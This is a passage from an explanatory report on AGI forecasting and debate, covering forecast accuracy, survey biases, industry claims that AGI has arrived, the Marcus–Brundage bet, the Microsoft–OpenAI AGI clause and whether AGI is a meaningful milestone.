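| score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
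| yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | about 2054 (AI Impacts' 2024 respondents) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders predicted would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

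The mathematics forecasts were the least accurate. LEAP's median expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. That is about 4% a year if spread evenly over the roughly 15 years to 2040, but OpenAI's agents produced their computer-checked Navier–Stokes proof within about a year of the panel's report. One such miss could be bad luck, though Todd, who expected faster progress than most panelists, had also given only a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027.

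The five misses in the table are less damning than five separate mistakes would be, because one wrong guess about the pace of progress would have led a forecaster to underestimate progress on nearly every question. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and that his own forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one.

Forecasts about AI's effect on ordinary work have a different record. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions and had settled five by September 2026. Only one had come true, which said AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The other four said that AI would make radiologists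 obsolete by 2021, and that by the end of 2025 it would write 90% of code, join the workforce as agents, and be smarter than any human. The ledger is deliberately limited to the loudest predictions, so a low success rate is unsurprising. Still, three of the four failed predictions were about jobs, and the one that came true was about a test with definite answers.

The errors in forecasting AI's progress in mathematics are a good reason to move dates for AGI closer, but not by the same amount, because most definitions of AGI are about jobs. A forecaster whose date for a famous theorem was 28 years too late could be much more accurate about when AI will be able to do every office job, because the remaining work is the kind that AI has been slower to master.

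Researchers' forecasts have moved both later and earlier. Of 18 milestones that AI Impacts asked about in 2016, such as folding laundry, respondents in 2022 and 2023 expected 15 to come later than the 2016 respondents had. Between 2022 and 2023, forecasts for 21 of 32 milestones moved earlier.

### Who answers, and how old the answers are

People inside the leading companies tend to expect faster change than academics do. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, found that academics were more skeptical that AI research could set off explosive growth. Company staff see new models months before outsiders do, which is a reason to take their expectations seriously. But people who think AGI is near are also more likely to join such a company, and they may own shares whose value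 depends on others believing the same. Interviews can't show which of these factors matters more.

AI Impacts' surveys probably include too few of these people. Portfolio reports that the leading companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its list. The 2024 response rate was also only 10%, after 19,874 invitations. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods describes several precautions, such as paying respondents and, in 2023, giving the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". AI Impacts also compared respondents with people who didn't reply, and found that researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond and expected HLMI sooner. The underrepresentation of both groups makes the survey's dates somewhat too late. AI Impacts recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

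The age of the answers is probably a bigger problem. Those behind the 2042 date were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, and they predate nearly all the models and results described in earlier sections. LEAP publishes much faster, but even its answers can be outdated within weeks. In April and May 2026, its experts predicted that the best 80% time horizon at the end of the year would be 3.4 hours. The best result known when the survey began was 1.5 hours, but on May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

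Opinions can also lag behind events. When LEAP asked again after nine months how important AI would be in 2040, the experts' average answer rose by only 0.2 on a ten-point scale, and 74% of the participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer. They may have expected most of the progress they had seen, or they may have been slow to change their minds. The autumn's results in mathematics are a better test, because LEAP's forecasts show that the panel did not expect them so soon. If its experts still give 2050 when they next answer the AGI question, they evidently don't think that proving theorems brings AI much closer to doing the other occupations.

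## Company claims that AGI has arrived, and the replies

LEAP's median expert put AGI in 2050. Some people in the industry say it is already here, and about a fifth of the researchers in the Cybernews poll agree. The best-known proponents of this view work for companies that sell AI or the chips it runs on, which is a reason to look closely at what each of them meant, though it doesn't make them wrong.

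### "Already here" in 2023

The earliest prominent claim that AGI had arrived came in a 2023 essay by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They argued that the language models of the time were AGI because they could do many things that nobody had directly trained them to do. They compared these models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer even though later computers far outperform it.

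Agüera y Arcas still holds this view. He told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains the means to do an open-ended range of other things. In people, other abilities don't depend on language in this way, since brain damage can leave someone unable to speak or understand words but still able to do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean division between language and reasoning, and that they can use other programs for tasks they do poorly.

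The essay's claim is hard to dispute as a claim about breadth, and Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind accepted much of it the same year when they rated ChatGPT "Emerging AGI". But a model can attempt many kinds of task without doing them well, so the essay doesn't establish that the models of 2023 could do people's work, which is the standard in OpenAI's charter. Anyone who accepts the essay's argument must also accept that AGI arrived years ago and changed less than people had expected.

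### Huang's billion-dollar app

In March 2026, the podcaster Lex Fridman discussed AGI with Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Fridman proposed a definition that he admitted might be ridiculous. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, the AI would have to do Huang's job by starting, growing and running a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Fridman asked whether this was five, 10, 15 or 20 years away. "I think it's now," Huang answered. "I think we've achieved AGI."

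Huang's reason was that Fridman had said a billion but hadn't said forever. He said an agent might make a simple app that a few billion people used for 50 cents each, and then go out of business. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero percent.

The billion-dollar definition was Fridman's, although Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, credits it to Huang. Fridman had asked for an AI that could build and manage a company, which takes years of decisions. Huang met the definition only by making it much easier, with an example that requires just one lucky product. If enough agents launch apps, one may well become a craze, but that would be poor evidence that the agent behind it could run a business.

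According to TechSpot, Huang also called the AGI milestone senseless on an earnings call in the summer and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. Most people would call competence at certain tasks narrow AI.

On September 6, three days after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Huang congratulated the company on X and wrote, "AGI has arrived." The post, quoted in PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Says GPT-6 Astra Brings AGI Closer*, did not define AGI. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Huang also promised 400,000 more chips. The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

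Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare that AGI had arrived. Huang did have one, since Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $96 billion, mostly from customers who are racing to build more capable AI. This incentive matters more for the choice of label than for claims about what Astra can do, because customers can test those claims but nobody can check the label without a definition.

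### Brockman's "AGI era"

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has sometimes been more specific. In the spring, according to R&D World, he said he was "70 to 80% there" and that AGI would come within a couple of years. He expected its abilities to still be uneven, but even the weakest to be good enough for almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer.

At the press briefing for Astra on September 3, he said that people might one day look back on the model as the point when AGI was created. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. He also admitted that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the word no longer triggered anything in a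 contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes this exchange from a New Stack report. Siegler takes Brockman's reply to mean that AGI has become a marketing term.

Brockman explained himself at more length in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognize as AGI, but it hadn't happened that way. He said the model that crossed most people's threshold might be the one before Astra, Astra itself or the next one. The interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that never stops learning. Brockman considered it a detail whether a system stores what it learns in its weights or in written notes. He thought it mattered more whether the system learns from its users and adapts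 to what they need.

This is a reasonable standard, and researchers could test it with a months-long experiment on learning like the one described earlier. But none of the benchmarks in OpenAI's launch post measures whether Astra gets better at a job over weeks. The standard also differs from the high floor that Brockman described in the spring, and he didn't say which of the two he thought Astra had met.

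His colleagues gave other answers. Huxiu notes that about a week before the launch, Sam Altman told *Time* that OpenAI was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Around the same time, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company had come 80% of the way to AGI. On another occasion, Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). OpenAI has been more careful than its president. Its launch materials made no formal claim to AGI, according to Business Standard.

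They also left out the evidence closest to the charter's definition. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* observes that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of economically valuable tasks. Neither a high score nor the lack of one would prove whether Astra was AGI, but the result would have been useful to readers. Independent results were mixed. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Astra the same overall score as the model it replaced. Astra did better on long knowledge-work tasks but worse, by a similar amount, on a test that weights tasks by economic value.

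### The tests Astra has taken

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, a research association, compared Astra with the tests researchers had proposed for general intelligence. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, test or standard of evidence, and that no test for AGI is generally accepted.

Astra came close to full marks on two demanding tests, FrontierMath's hardest tier and the ARC-AGI-3 games, though in the games only with the harness that preserved its reasoning. It got 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. The AGI Society had evidence only from earlier GPT models for two of the oldest proposed tests, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to produce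 something that its designers can't explain from the way they built it. Some other abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence had never been directly tested in Astra, and a language model alone can't take tests that require a body, such as the coffee test.

The AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, but a stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra helped formalize and verify it.

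No test for AGI has been generally accepted, partly because the proposed tests measure such different things, from conversation to employment. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of human intelligence, and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI because it is general.

### A bet on ten tasks

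Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, tried to get around this problem with a list. In Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published in December 2024, they agreed that success at eight of ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality. They left out physical tasks. Going by their descriptions and the order of the list, the tasks fall into three groups:

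| Whose level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| ordinary adults | follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| experts | write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; turn a plain-language description into more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| the most proficient people | write a Pulitzer-caliber book; write an Oscar-caliber screenplay; make a Nobel-caliber discovery; convert published proofs into a form that a computer can check |

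If AI systems can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage breaks even only if his chance of winning is about 91%. In an early snapshot of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

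A panel of judges will decide the bet, and no formal scoring has appeared yet. Some of the best evidence that AI can do the tasks is now for those that once looked hardest. AI systems have written computer-checkable proofs of very long arguments, though the bet requires converting 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The Navier–Stokes result could plausibly count as the discovery, if the judges accept mathematics and decide that people were little enough involved. The ARC-AGI-3 results are good evidence on new video games, but those games are far simpler than most that people buy. It's less clear whether any system can reliably write an Oscar-worthy screenplay or 10,000 lines of bug-free code.

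Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that by this standard "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". Halperin had recently asked GPT-5.6 to move some old playlists from iTunes to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

The standard is higher than it appears, though. A system that matched ordinary adults and experts on everything in their two groups would score six and fail. To pass, it would also need at least two of the last four, which hardly anybody could do. Passing would be strong evidence of AGI, but a system could fail and still meet most of the definitions discussed earlier.

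### What the critics want instead

Walsh told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He confidently predicted that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, a prediction anyone can test. One such failure wouldn't rule out AGI for Agüera y Arcas, who requires only breadth, but many would count against the high floor that Brockman described in the spring.

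Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, doubts that Astra is AGI because there is no stable definition to judge it by. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", which she considers hard to turn into anything measurable. Her objection applies equally to people who are sure that AGI hasn't arrived.

Ben Goertzel and Joscha Bach want abilities that current models lack. Goertzel complains that Astra has no creative spark and does only what he could do himself. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because a system that could do everything Goertzel can would be AGI by almost any definition, even if it could do nothing more. He could also do everything a pocket calculator does, so his remark doesn't show how many of his abilities Astra has. Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be much more compact than a person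 and wouldn't need vast computing power for the simplest query. Such a system would be better, but few definitions of AGI require that compactness or efficiency.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), Marcus calls Astra a genuine advance. He feels vindicated because it solved unfamiliar games by building explicit symbolic models of them, an approach he had recommended for years. He thinks it is still unclear how robust this ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. The results on freelance projects and company assignments suggest he is right about such tasks, although most of those results come from other models.

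### The clause in Microsoft's contract

For several years a declaration of AGI would have had legal consequences. Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI by 2023, and Huxiu estimates that it took in about $30 billion from the partnership between 2023 and 2025, mostly by selling computing power. The AGI clause put part of that business at risk. It changed several times:

| Stage | What AGI would have changed | Who or what decided |
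|---|---|---|
| original clause | Microsoft would lose its rights to later technology | OpenAI's board |
| 2023 | the same | a reported profit threshold of about $100 billion |
| October 2025 | OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would end | OpenAI, if an independent panel of experts confirmed it |
| April 2026 | nothing | fixed dates: payments until 2030, Microsoft's license until 2032 |

The original clause was meant to keep AGI from becoming one company's private property. But the contract didn't define AGI, and OpenAI's board would have decided whether it had arrived, even though OpenAI had a large stake in the answer. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that a panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. They also extended Microsoft's rights to models and products until 2032, including any built after AGI, so less depended on the panel's verdict than had depended on the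 board's decision under the original clause. In February 2026, the companies confirmed that the definition and the procedure had not changed.

The panel never had to rule, because the companies removed the condition on April 27. Under the agreement, as quoted by Tech Trenches, OpenAI's payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". On September 3, Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era.

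Huxiu does not conclude from the order of events that OpenAI dropped the legal test in order to use the term AGI freely, since there are many commercial reasons to change a contract. The change does affect how credible Brockman's remark is. Before April, declaring AGI would have saved OpenAI money, so outsiders would have had good reason to distrust the claim. By September a declaration no longer had that effect, so OpenAI had one less motive to exaggerate. But the change also removed the only procedure that would have made OpenAI defend the claim before independent experts.

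### Is AGI a milestone at all?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan would regard most of this dispute as unimportant. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they argued that no threshold of general ability will have sudden effects, so a company's announcement that it has crossed one gives businesses and governments nothing to act on. The first nuclear explosion, by contrast, obviously worked and immediately changed what its owners could do. A more capable AI has to spread through the economy before it has that kind of effect. A hospital, for example, has to connect it to patient records, train staff, settle who is liable for its mistakes and persuade regulators, and these steps don't go any faster if the developer calls the model AGI.

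Financial markets moved much as this argument implies. On the first trading day after Huang's post, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15%, while Nvidia's fell 2%, according to Roytburg. Halperin thinks real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates give a clearer signal than shares. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer lenders higher rates. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected growth adds about a point to real rates, so they would be somewhere near 10% if investors believed that AI would bring growth of 10% a year. Real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centers, but Astra hardly moved them. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term government bond yields have on average fallen slightly around major model releases.

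Market prices reflect what investors believe, and investors could be as wrong about AI as most forecasters were about its progress in mathematics. The more serious reply to Kapoor and Narayanan is that AI research doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy. If AI can do this research, its developers can use it internally the same day to improve the next model. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled suggests that this has begun. Hospitals, for example, might notice nothing for a year and then be offered AI far more capable than they had planned for.

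If that happens, Kapoor and Narayanan will have been wrong about sudden effects, but they could still be right about the term "AGI". The threshold would be skill at AI research, which a system might reach while it was still unable to run a shop. Developers already act on some specific thresholds. Fried reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's release and restricted its strongest hacking abilities because the model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. That level has a written definition, and OpenAI acted on it before the public had seen the model.
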